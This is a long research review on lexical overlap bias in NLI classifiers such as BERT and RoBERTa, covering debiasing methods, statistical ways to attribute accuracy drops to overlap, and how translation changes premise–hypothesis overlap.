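Balancing the fine-tuning data helped only partly. When Rajaee and colleagues sampled equal numbers of each label at four levels of overlap, BERT still predicted "entailment" too often on HANS. With the largest balanced set, its accuracy was 86.8% on entailment examples and 15.8% on non-entailment examples. Results varied widely between runs, and accuracy on MNLI was lower than with ordinary samples of the same size (53.2% against 61.4%). So the imbalance in the data probably isn't the only cause of the shortcut.

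### Do debiasing methods need the exceptions?

Rajaee and colleagues ran another experiment that seems to contradict Tu and colleagues. They trained an encoder on MNLI and then trained it further on about 66,000 "forgettable" examples, pairs that a simple bag-of-words model never learned or learned once and then forgot. These pairs include an unusually large share of the exceptions. The extra training raised BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed items from 29.3% to 55.9% but lowered it on entailed items from 98.5% to 91.8%.

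If the exceptions caused this improvement, removing them from the forgettable set should undo it. Rajaee and colleagues removed all 782 non-entailments with full overlap, and BERT still scored 50.3% on the non-entailed items. When they removed all 6,350 non-entailments with overlap of at least 0.8, it scored 51.1%. They conclude that the exceptions are not the main reason the method works.

The two studies don't really conflict, because they removed the exceptions at different stages. Tu and colleagues' encoders never saw the removed examples, whereas Rajaee and colleagues' encoders had already trained on all of MNLI, including the exceptions, before the second stage began. The remaining forgettable examples were also hard for a bag-of-words model, so they could still discourage reliance on individual words. Tu and colleagues also removed more examples: 6.4% of MNLI, or about 25,000 pairs,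 which is roughly four times the largest set of exceptions that Rajaee and colleagues removed.

The exceptions may also matter more than Rajaee and colleagues' conclusion suggests. For RoBERTa, the second stage raised accuracy on non-entailed items from 48.2% to 69.7%, but only to 60.8% without the 6,350 pairs. Removing the pairs therefore eliminated about two fifths of the gain, which the overall HANS score does not show because accuracy on entailed items rose. Removing the exceptions from both stages would better test whether the method can work without them.

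At low overlap, the forgettable method and simply training for 20 passes both did about as badly as ordinary training. Training for 20 passes also hardly helped on HANS in these experiments, raising BERT's accuracy from 63.9% to 65.8% and giving RoBERTa no gain. Tu and colleagues and Bandel and colleagues reported much larger effects, so longer training does not seem to be a dependable remedy.

### Adding exceptions

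The most direct remedy is to add more exceptions to the training data. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from HANS's 30 templates, half of them entailments, and added them to MNLI, making it about 8% larger. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS and ESIM scored at least 99%, and neither lost accuracy on MNLI. DA, which ignores word order, reached only 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

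A model could score 100% by memorising which template goes with which label. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the training five times, each time withholding six of the 30 templates and testing on those. The table shows some of BERT's results on the withheld templates.

| Withheld type | Correct label | MNLI only | With other HANS types |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | Not entailed | 0 | 100 |
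| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | Not entailed | 22 | 98 |
| Probably the artists saw the authors → The artists saw the authors | Not entailed | 8 | 84 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | Not entailed | 39 | 8 |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | Not entailed | 0 | 0 |
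| The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | Entailed | 100 | 0 |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors → The banker ran | Entailed | 100 | 3 |

BERT did learn something general, since it became able to reject hypotheses that swap the subject and object without having seen any in the added data. It failed most clearly on passives. When the added data contained only non-entailed passives, BERT rejected all the entailed ones. When it contained only entailed passives, BERT accepted all the non-entailed ones. It had apparently learned to give every passive the same label without learning how the passive works.

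Some of the improvement transferred to the separate test set of comparisons on which BERT had also done badly. BERT's accuracy on the short non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73%, but only from 26% to 33% on the long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the short pairs improved more because most of the added sentences are also short.

Models probably need more exceptions when the exceptions are more complicated. Tu and colleagues found that encoders trained directly on HANS quickly reached 100% accuracy. On PAWS, a set of paraphrase questions with swapped words and longer, more complex sentences, they struggled to reach 90% with nearly 12,000 training examples.

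Every added pair has full overlap, so the new data don't cover entailments that share few words with their premises, such as the inference that the couple sitting in the grass are "people outside". Someone would have to write or select such examples and add them to the training data.

Filtering a dataset can weaken the correlation between overlap and label at both high and low overlap. *SEA-NLI* measures this with a baseline that predicts the label from each pair's Jaccard similarity alone, choosing "entailment" when it is high, "contradiction" when it is in the middle and "neutral" when it is low. The baseline scored 56.95% before filtering, and 54.09% and 39.66% on the normal and hard versions of the finished dataset. The score on the hard version is not far above chance, which makes that version a fairer test but does not show whether training on data filtered this way would remove the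 bias from a model.

### Discounting what a biased model already predicts

Another family of methods leaves the data alone and changes how much a model learns from each example. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, first train a deliberately biased model on limited information, such as the overlapping words or the hypothesis alone. They then freeze it and train the main model in combination with it:

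p_combined(y | x) ∝ p_biased(y | I(x)) × p_main(y | x)

Here x is the full pair, I(x) is the limited information and y is a label. Training maximizes the combined probability of the correct label but updates only the main model. At test time, the researchers use the main model alone. Researchers often call this method a product of experts because it multiplies the predictions of the main and biased models.

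Suppose there are two labels, and a pair has full overlap. The biased model gives entailment a probability of 0.9, while the main model has no opinion yet and gives it 0.5. The products are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for entailment and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for non-entailment. Dividing each by their sum gives combined probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The error signal, which determines how strongly the example changes the main model's score for the correct label, is:

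error signal = 1 − p_combined(correct label)

The signal is 0.1 if the correct label is entailment, because the biased model already assigns most of the probability to that label, and 0.9 if the correct label is non-entailment. In ordinary training, it would be 0.5 either way.

In MNLI, about nine in ten such pairs are entailments. In ordinary training on ten pairs, the nine entailments push the main model towards "entailment" with a total strength of 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the one exception pushes it away with a strength of 0.5. With the biased model included, the pushes are 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so they cancel out. Full overlap by itself no longer moves the main model, which can reduce its loss only by learning something else that distinguishes the exception.

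He and colleagues tried three biased models. One saw only the hypothesis, one saw the words of both sentences without their order, and one used hand-picked features, including the shared words, Jaccard similarity, negation and the difference in length. The table shows the results for BERT. The MNLI column gives accuracy and the others give F1 scores. The three HANS columns cover non-entailed items, and the last column covers entailed MNLI items with "and true is true" added to lower their overlap.

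| Biased model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Lowered overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 19.2 |
| Hypothesis only | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 | 27.5 |
| Unordered words | 82.1 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 | 18.3 |
| Hand-picked features | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 | 15.0 |

All three versions greatly reduced the bias at full overlap, and the hand-picked features did so most evenly. But the best result on the lexical overlap items came from using a biased model that never saw the premise and so could not have detected overlap. Some of the improvement may have come from longer training, since He and colleagues trained BERT for eight passes through the data with this method and four without it. The weaker models lost more accuracy. With the hand-picked features, DA's accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.2% to 58.8% and ESIM's from 78.1% to 68.9%.

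At lower overlap, the two biased models that could detect shared words did not help BERT. He et al. note that the extra clause also makes the input unusual, and that the model with hand-picked features did not do much worse on these items than on MNLI. This test may therefore not measure overlap bias very well, but results on SNLI's ordinary sentences are similar. Rajaee et al. used the same kind of method with a very small encoder as the biased model, and found no real improvement on entailed items with low overlap.

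In principle, the formula works at both high and low overlap. If the biased model gives non-entailment a probability of 0.9 at low overlap, the main model should learn more from the entailments there. Perhaps it fails there because those entailments depend on knowing that a couple are people or that grass is outdoors, which the main model cannot learn through reweighting.

Even at full overlap, part of the apparent gain comes from the model answering "entailment" less often. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiments, the method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed items from 29.3% to 62.2%, but lowered it on the entailed ones from 98.5% to 71.6%. Overall accuracy rose by only 3 points, and accuracy on MNLI fell by about 4.

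### Generating the rest of the sentence

Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, tried to make it impossible for the shared words alone to determine the label. They split each pair into the shared words B and the remaining words R. Their model receives a label and the pair with all the unshared words masked, and has to produce the complete pair. To classify an item, they try each label in turn and choose the one that makes the actual remaining words most probable. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

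p(y | B, R) = p(R | y, B) / Σ_y′ p(R | y′, B)

Asael and colleagues prove that such a model is unbiased, meaning that its average prediction for any given B is the same for every label. But the average is over continuations to which the model itself assigns high probability, so the proof does not guarantee good behaviour on unusual sentences.

The test used MNLI items and a "hard" subset that a model given only the shared words had labelled incorrectly. The generative model scored 63.7% on all the items and 65.6% on the hard ones, so it showed no sign of depending on the shared words. An ordinary classifier built on the same pre-trained model, BART, scored 86.4% and 79.7%. It was more biased but also more accurate on both sets.

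The hard subset is a broader test than HANS because it can include both non-entailments with many shared words and entailments with few. However, Asael and colleagues do not report the two groups separately. On HANS, the generative model scored between 50.7% and 57.7% on the three heuristics. Asael and colleagues suggest this is because the model learned from inputs with many masks, while HANS pairs have almost none.

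The method's main weakness is that the model must predict every word, although only a few words usually determine the label. Training the model further as a classifier raised its scores to 79.9% and 75.0%, but some of the bias returned.

### Finding shortcuts automatically, and what happens to the others

Most of these methods require someone to know the shortcut in advance. *UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for shortcuts. An LLM proposes patterns, written in code as true-or-false checks on a sentence pair, and a statistical test keeps those that predict a label. Another LLM then edits examples to remove a pattern while preserving the label, to see whether the classifier's prediction changes. The search found ten patterns in MNLI, including three versions of high overlap. BERT depended on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six.

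The best debiasing method in that study was a product of experts with extra weight on rare combinations of pattern and label. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. RoBERTa with ordinary training did better than debiased BERT, so choosing a better pre-trained encoder may help more than debiasing a weaker one. The overlap patterns all link high overlap to entailment, so the results provide little evidence about low overlap.

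Removing one shortcut can also make some correct answers wrong. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses this with a simplified linear model with two labels, in which valid evidence and shortcuts each add to or subtract from the correct answer's score. Suppose that valid evidence has a weight of 1, overlap 1.5 and negation 1. For a non-entailed pair with high overlap and the word "not", overlap lowers the score and negation raises it, so the score is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5 and the model is correct. If training removes the model's reliance on negation, the score falls to −0.5 and the model gets the pair wrong.

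Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst-affected group never falls as training removes more shortcuts, although other groups can get worse. Experiments with image classifiers showed the same pattern. For NLI, this means that accuracy on some items may fall after debiasing even if the method worked, and that a good HANS score is not enough to judge a method by.

The analysis also covers remedies that train on edited examples, where an edit may change the correct label without anyone noticing. With noise-free training data, a single mistake of this kind can make the linear model ignore the valid evidence and rely entirely on the remaining shortcuts. Such mistakes are a particular risk for overlap, because replacing a shared word often changes what follows from the premise. *UNMASK* reports a check of 100 edits that its system had accepted, six of which had changed the label.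 It used these edits to test classifiers, not to train them, but training on such edits would carry the same risk.

*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) reports that fine-tuning LLMs on NLI data improves accuracy on test items from the training dataset but causes a large drop on other datasets. Choosing more complex training examples helped on the difficult datasets, and using examples written by an LLM helped on the easier ones. The study also found that recent LLMs are much more robust than encoders to a change of dataset.

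*C2PO* (2025) trains LLMs to prefer unbiased answers over biased ones, and creates the biased answers by telling a model to rely on a named shortcut, such as word overlap. It tests for this shortcut with the lexical overlap part of HANS. A model could score well there and still reject entailed hypotheses that share few words with their premises.

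## How would one test whether overlap explains a drop in accuracy?

A model can rely on overlap even when overlap explains none of a particular drop in its accuracy. To estimate how much of a drop overlap explains, a researcher needs to know how overlap differs between the old and new test sets and how the model's accuracy varies with overlap.

### Splitting the drop in two

Suppose the researcher sorts the items in both test sets into bins by overlap. Overall accuracy can fall because more of the items are in bins where the model was already weak, or because the model now does worse within the bins. Let w_k be the share of old items in bin k and a_k the model's accuracy on them, and let w′_k and a′_k be the same figures for the new items. Then:

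change in accuracy = Σ (w′_k − w_k) × a_k + Σ w′_k × (a′_k − a_k)

The first sum is the composition effect, which is the change we would expect if only the mix of items had changed. The second is the within-bin effect. Here is an example with two bins:

| Bin | Old share | New share | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Low overlap | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

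Accuracy falls from 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.84 to 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.72. The composition effect is (−0.2) × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 = −0.02, and the within-bin effect is 0.2 × (−0.10) + 0.8 × (−0.10) = −0.10. So the change in overlap accounts for 2 of the 12 points, and the other 10 come from lower accuracy on items with similar overlap.

Demographers have long used this kind of calculation, for example to find how much of the difference between two death rates comes from differences in the populations' ages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace it to a 1955 paper by the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa. Kitagawa multiplied the change in each share by the average of the two groups' rates, whereas the formula above uses the old rate. Both methods give the same result here because accuracy fell equally in both bins. But if the new accuracies were 0.85 and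 0.65, the composition effect would be 2 points using the old accuracies, 4 using the new ones and 3 using the average, so more than one version is worth reporting.

The formula also needs an old accuracy for every bin, and the old test set may have no items in some of them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get around this by comparing old and new accuracy on a shared mix, made up of the kinds of item that are common in both sets:

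shared share of bin k ∝ (w_k × w′_k) / (w_k + w′_k)

In the example, the shared mix is 28% high overlap and 72% low overlap. Moving from the old mix to the shared mix lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, switching from the old accuracies to the new ones lowers it by 10, and moving from the shared mix to the new mix lowers it by 0.8. The 1.2 and 0.8 add up to the same 2 points as before. The 0.8 would also include any loss on a bin that exists only in the new set. Cai and colleagues designed the method to work with any feature of the data, so a researcher could use it with overlap.

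Neither version proves that overlap caused the drop. Items with low overlap might also have longer sentences and be harder for that reason. If the bins are too wide, the within-bin effect can also include part of the effect of overlap. For example, Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT did far worse on non-entailed items with full overlap than on those with slightly less. If a single bin held everything above 0.8, a shift between those two groups would appear as a within-bin effect.

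Overlap can predict a model's errors without explaining a drop in accuracy. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* makes the same point about poverty: a person's race may help predict whether they are poor, but changes in the population's racial make-up explain little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Likewise, if the old and new test sets have the same distribution of overlap, the composition effect is zero however biased the model is. Comparing average overlap isn't enough to check this, because a set of items with medium overlap can have the same average as a set that is half high and half low.

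### Why the labels must be kept apart

An overlap bias helps a model on some items and hurts it on others, and the two effects can cancel out. Consider a model with these accuracies:

| | Entailment | Non-entailment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Low overlap | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The model is heavily biased, since a change in overlap moves its accuracy on each label by 30 points. If the two labels are equally common in each bin, these changes cancel, so overall accuracy is 0.80 in both and doesn't reflect the effect of overlap.

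Something similar happens in real data. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiment, BERT's accuracy on entailed items was about 21 points lower at containment of 0.2–0.4 than at 0.6–0.8, but its accuracy on non-entailed items was about 9 points higher. With equal numbers of each, average accuracy would be only about 6 points lower.

Ignoring labels can also lead a researcher to blame the wrong cause. Suppose the labels are balanced, and 80% of the entailments and 20% of the non-entailments in the old test set have high overlap. The model in the table scores 0.89. The items are then rewritten so that half of the entailments and half of the non-entailments have high overlap, and the model's score falls to 0.80. Half of all items have high overlap in both sets, so sorting by overlap alone gives a composition effect of zero and attributes the whole 9-point drop to something else. But the model's accuracy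 on each combination of overlap and label has not changed. Sorting by both overlap and label gives a composition effect of 9 points, which is the whole drop.

A change in the mix of labels can also confound the comparison, because overlap usually differs between labels. Even after filtering, the average Jaccard similarity in *SEA-NLI* is 0.41 for entailments, 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral pairs. A new test set with a smaller share of entailments could therefore have lower average overlap even if nobody had reworded any pairs.

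### Regression on individual items

Sorting by both overlap and label can leave very few items in some groups. A regression avoids this by using each item's exact overlap. Logistic regression suits answers that are either right or wrong, and predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability:

log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁O + β₂E + β₃(O × E) + β₄N

O is the item's overlap, E is 1 for entailments and 0 for other items, and N is 1 for items from the new test set. The product O × E lets the effect of overlap differ between the two labels. That effect is β₁ for non-entailments and β₁ + β₃ for entailments, so an overlap bias should make β₁ negative and β₁ + β₃ positive. For the biased model in the table above, with O set to 1 for high overlap and 0 for low, β₁ is −2.33 and β₁ + β₃ is +2.33. For the same model, a regression that leaves out the label gives overlap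 a coefficient of 0.

β₄ measures the part of the drop that remains after accounting for overlap and label. In the example where accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.80, it is −0.70 in a regression that includes only N, and 0 once the other terms are added. Logistic coefficients can shift a little when any useful predictor is added, so it is safer to compare the accuracies that the regressions predict.

The regression should also include other features that may have changed along with overlap, such as sentence length and word frequency. For example, a paraphrase that removes a shared word may replace it with a rarer one. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) finds that LLMs rely on word frequency when they answer NLI questions, and that fine-tuning on NLI data makes them rely on it more.

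*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) used this approach on a different question. It tested whether the strength of 42 language models' preferences between answers predicted how often people answered the same everyday reasoning questions correctly. Adding two surface features, the frequency of three-word sequences and how improbable the text was under GPT-2, changed the main coefficient only from 0.050 to 0.049, so those features explained almost none of the link. Similarly, if adding overlap to an NLI regression barely changed the estimated drop in accuracy, that would suggest overlap explained little of it. But a regression can only adjust for measured features, so it can't establish a cause by itself.

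### Comparing two versions of the same items

When the new test set is a translation or paraphrase of the old one, each item has a counterpart, and the researcher can see which answers changed. McNemar's test uses only the items on which the model was right once and wrong once. If b is the number it got right in the original version and wrong in the new one, and c is the number for which the reverse happened:

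χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 items falls from 84% to 72%, with b = 180 and c = 60. Then χ² = 120² / 240 = 60, far above 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance. When b + c is small, an exact version of the test is better. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact version when b + c is below 25. The choice can matter in borderline cases even with large test sets. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) describes a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 items. Its p-value was 0.049 by the formula above and 0.054 by the exact test.

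A significant result means that the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't identify the cause. The test is more informative when applied only to items whose overlap stayed the same. If accuracy fell on those as well, a change in overlap can't be the reason, at least as far as the chosen measure captures overlap. Among items whose overlap decreased, an overlap bias should turn correct answers into wrong ones mainly for entailments, and wrong answers into correct ones mainly for non-entailments. A fall in accuracy on both labels would suggest that something other than overlap bias contributed.

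A result that isn't significant is weak evidence if the test set is small. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the smallest difference between two models that various test sets could detect 80% of the time. It was 0.67 points for MNLI's 9,796 matched items and 1.23 points for 3,000 RTE items. The number of items required depends on how many answers change. The formula that Kotawala uses is equivalent to:

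items needed = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here d is the share of items on which the model goes from right to wrong or wrong to right, δ is the net change in accuracy, and 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. To detect a 2-point drop, a researcher would need about 4,700 items if d is 24% and about 2,000 if d is 10%.

These calculations assume that the items are independent, but often they aren't. In XNLI, for example, three hypotheses share each premise. When Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number of neighbouring model pairs that one benchmark could not reliably separate rose from four to six out of nine.

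### Changing the overlap on purpose

The best evidence that overlap causes the drop comes from changing the overlap while keeping the meaning the same. For example, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "physician" in the hypothesis lowers containment from 1 to 0.75. Replacing it in both sentences introduces the same new word but leaves containment at 1. If accuracy falls much more after the first edit than after the second, the word "physician" itself is probably not the cause. Naik and colleagues had no such control for the clauses they added.

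The comparison is still imperfect, because the first edit also requires the model to treat "physician" and "doctor" as synonyms. A researcher could test synonyms separately and keep only those the model handles correctly. The researcher should also check that each label is still right, since even careful edits sometimes change it.

An edit can also make a sentence less natural. *Caliper* (2026) tested whether LLMs depend on familiar words when they reason about causes, by replacing the names of variables with placeholders. This produced awkward phrases such as "X₂ coffee" when the placeholder replaced a word like "drinking". *Caliper* argues that grammar was not the main reason for its results, because they were consistent across several kinds of question.

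Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures only how sensitive the model is to overlap. To explain a particular drop, the researcher also has to know how much overlap changed in the new test set. Suppose that lowering containment by 0.25 reduces a model's accuracy on entailments by 4 points. If containment is only 0.05 lower for the new entailments and the effect is roughly proportional, overlap would account for less than 1 point of the drop.

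### What researchers have found with these methods

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) give a good example of the composition calculation in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They studied SQuAD, a dataset in which a model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. They built new test sets from Wikipedia, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, using nearly the same procedure as SQuAD, and tested more than 100 models. Scores hardly changed on the new Wikipedia set but fell by an average of 14.0 F1 points on Reddit. F1 measures how closely the words of a model's answer match a correct one.

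To test whether the Reddit questions were harder, Miller and colleagues grouped questions by syntactic divergence, which compares the grammatical structure of the question with that of the sentence containing the answer. They weighted each model's old score at each level of divergence by how common that level was on Reddit. This predicted an average loss of 1.9 points, about 14% of the actual loss. Grouping by type of answer instead, such as people or places, predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points. Grouping by the kind of reasoning required predicted almost no loss, though this relied on only 192 hand-labelled questions per dataset.

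People's scores fell by only 2.9 points on Reddit, so most of the drop in the models' scores can't have come from questions that nobody could answer. Miller and colleagues tested one feature at a time, and several features together might explain more. Their results are also about grammar in question answering, so we can't tell from them how much word overlap would explain in NLI. But they do show that a plausible measure of difficulty can account for very little of a large drop.

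Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024), in *Simpler becomes Harder*, used edit distance for a different comparison, between a sentence and a simplified version of it. They gave both versions, in English, German or Italian, to classifiers for topic, sentiment and similar tasks. They measured distance in characters and divided it by the length of the original. When the distance was larger, more classifiers tended to change their answers, with a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) of 0.34 in English and Italian and 0.35 in German. Sentences on which no classifier changed its answer had the smallest average distance. But the average did not keep rising with the number of classifiers that changed, and the researchers concluded that the choice of words mattered more than the amount of editing.

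That distance, like the distance between a dialect sentence and its standard original, does not measure the overlap between a premise and a hypothesis. Anschütz and colleagues also counted changed answers rather than errors, and some of the changes may have been corrections. The correlation of 0.34 therefore isn't the share of a drop in accuracy that overlap explains.

Negru and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of words that differ between premise and hypothesis, after reducing words to their dictionary forms. One of their models, a RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI, scored 89.9% on MNLI and 56.6% on SICK. Their plots are a step towards explaining such a drop, but they do not separate items by label or show how much of the drop comes from the different mix of items in the two datasets.

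A RoBERTa-large trained on SICK scored 90.6% on the same SICK test. Both models were tested on the same items, so a difference in the items' overlap cannot explain the 34-point gap between the models. The models could still differ in how they use overlap, since they learned from different data. Negru and colleagues found that models tested on the dataset they were trained on kept their accuracy even when many words differed, and took this as a clear sign of overfitting. Without separate results for each label, though, steady accuracy could also mean that gains on non-entailments offset losses on entailments.

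## When overlap changes, does accuracy change with it?

Two studies have attributed a fall in accuracy to a loss of overlap between premise and hypothesis. In 2020, Artetxe and colleagues argued that translation reduces overlap and that this makes models trained on ordinary English less accurate. In 2025, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri made a similar argument about metaphors rewritten in literal language. Artetxe and colleagues did not measure overlap, and Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri measured it only as raw character distance.

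### Why separate translation should lower overlap

In the premise "The doctor near the judge danced" and the hypothesis "The doctor danced", a Spanish translator can translate the first noun as "doctor" or "médico". If the two translations use different words for it, they share fewer words than the English sentences do, although both are correct. This can happen in XNLI, where premises and hypotheses were translated separately, or when a machine translation system receives one sentence at a time. Translating the Spanish back into English can make the wording diverge further.

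Translation can also raise overlap. *Data and Representation for Turkish Natural Language Inference* (2020) points out that "boy" and "girl" can both become "çocuk" in Turkish. A sentence about a boy running and one about a girl running can then both become "Çocuk koşuyor", which turns a contradiction into an entailment. But entailed pairs usually start with the most shared words, so inconsistent translation can lower their overlap the most.

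### Training on translated text

Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and its multilingual relative XLM-R on the original English MNLI and on back-translated versions, in which a system had translated each sentence into Spanish or Finnish and then back into English. They also fine-tuned XLM-R on the Spanish and Finnish translations. Each sentence had only one translation, so the translated versions had no more examples than the original, and extra data could not explain any improvement.

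The models were tested on XNLI's development set in two ways. Either a system translated the items into English first, or XLM-R processed them in their own languages. The table shows average accuracy across XNLI's 15 languages when Finnish was the other training language.

| Model and test items | Original training data | Back-translated | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, items translated into English | 77.7 | 82.3 | not tested |
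| XLM-R, items translated into English | 77.9 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| XLM-R, items in their own languages | 81.0 | 83.2 | 83.4 |

Back-translated training data raised RoBERTa's average by 4.6 points, but its accuracy on XNLI's original English items barely changed (91.2% to 91.4%). XLM-R did better on English test items after training on Finnish than after training on English, apparently because the Finnish training data and the English test items were both machine-translated.

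Only the English items in XNLI are untranslated, so Artetxe and colleagues built another test set to separate the effects of translation from those of language. They took premises from five Spanish websites, including a newspaper and a literature blog, and asked native speakers to write 2,490 hypotheses in Spanish. They then had the items translated into English, once by professionals and once by machine.

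| Model | Training data | Original Spanish | Human English translation | Machine English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | Original | 81.0 | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| XLM-R | Back-translated via Finnish | 80.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| RoBERTa | Original | n/a | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| RoBERTa | Back-translated via Finnish | n/a | 80.5 | 80.5 |

Training on back-translated data improved accuracy on the translated items but not on the Spanish originals. The other kinds of translated training data had the same effect, and they changed accuracy on the originals by at most 0.4 points, about as much as it varies between runs.

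The first row is good evidence that translation itself lowers accuracy. XLM-R was trained on the task in English, yet it scored 3.5 points lower on the professional English translation than on the Spanish original. Training on back-translated data reduced that gap to 2.0 points. More than half of the gap remained, so much of the loss must come from something this training did not fix, such as meaning lost in translation.

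### Signs that overlap is responsible

Artetxe and colleagues offer evidence that back-translation changed the overlap between premises and hypotheses. On the stress test that adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, back-translated training raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.9% to 80.6% and XLM-R's from 67.3% to 76.7%. The models had become less sensitive to hypothesis words that do not occur in the premise, as expected if they had trained on pairs with less overlap.

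However, the same training made them worse at recognising opposites. On pairs such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.6%. A model that had only stopped relying on overlap should have improved on these pairs. Perhaps the models learned from back-translated text that different words in the two sentences often mean the same thing, which is useful for "doctor" and "physician" but not for "love" and "hate". RoBERTa also got worse at numerical reasoning (65.7% to 57.2%) and better at ignoring irrelevant negation (59.1% to 67.8%), so back-translation clearly changed more than the use of overlap.

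The other evidence is that XLM-R's answers shifted in the direction an overlap bias would cause. Each label is correct for a third of XNLI's items. When trained on original English, XLM-R predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English items but only 27.0% of the translated ones, and its share of neutral answers rose to 37.8%. After training on back-translated data, it predicted entailment for 33.1% of the translated items.

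Artetxe and colleagues then corrected the balance directly. They added a constant to the score of each label, separately for each language, until the model gave every label as often as it was correct. This raised the original RoBERTa from 77.7% to 80.6%, and the back-translated one only from 82.3% to 82.8%. So the correction alone achieved 2.9 of the 4.6 points that back-translation had gained. (It requires knowing how common each label is in the test set, which the researchers call a form of cheating, so they used it here only for analysis.)

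A shortage of entailment answers can also have causes other than overlap. Models may default to "neutral" when text is strange, as they might have done with the added clauses. It is also possible that the model is right and the label is wrong. *XNLIeu* compared raw machine translation into Basque with a version that professionals had corrected. The most common label-changing error turned entailments and contradictions into neutral pairs. For example, "No, I live off campus" became "I don't live off campus". A model that correctly answers "neutral" to such a pair is marked wrong. Fine-tuned models scored 2 to 6 points lower on the uncorrected Basque.

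How often labels change depends on the translation. Bilingual annotators matched XNLI's labels almost as often in French as in English, but in *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) agreement with the labels fell from 71.25% in English to 63.25% in Myanmar. Changed labels are therefore a bigger concern for RoBERTa's results, which rely on machine translation, than for XLM-R's 27.0%, which comes from professional translations.

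### Did overlap actually fall?

Artetxe and colleagues (2020) infer that overlap fell because translating the premise and hypothesis separately is "likely to reduce" it. They report no measurement of overlap for XNLI or for their back-translated training data. Some later papers treat the inference as a finding. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, list reduced overlap among the 2020 study's results. Dutta Chowdhury, Jalota and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts*, cite reduced overlap to explain why their models did worse on SNLI pairs back-translated through German, but they did not measure overlap either.

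The results of Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues don't fit the 2020 explanation very well. A simple classifier using BERT's sentence embeddings scored 65.6% when trained and tested on original SNLI, but 58.4% when trained and tested on back-translated SNLI. If accuracy fell only because the training and test data didn't match, matching them should have removed most of the loss. The task could have become harder because lower overlap weakened a useful clue, or because translation through German lost information.

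In *SICKNL*, Wijnholds and Moortgat (2021) measured overlap before and after translation. They translated SICK into Dutch by machine, one sentence at a time, and corrected the output by hand. They define overlap as the number of shared words divided by the length of the shorter sentence. Average overlap fell from 66.91% in English to 58.99% in Dutch, and multilingual BERT's accuracy fell from 87.02% to 84.53%. This supports the claim that translating sentences separately lowers overlap, even when people try to keep their word choices consistent.

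The Dutch results are limited evidence that lower overlap caused the lower accuracy. Wijnholds and Moortgat offer that explanation only as a hypothesis. They fine-tuned the models on Dutch for the Dutch test, so the models could adjust to the lower overlap. The Dutch text also has 23% more distinct words than the English, and multilingual BERT may be worse at Dutch than at English.

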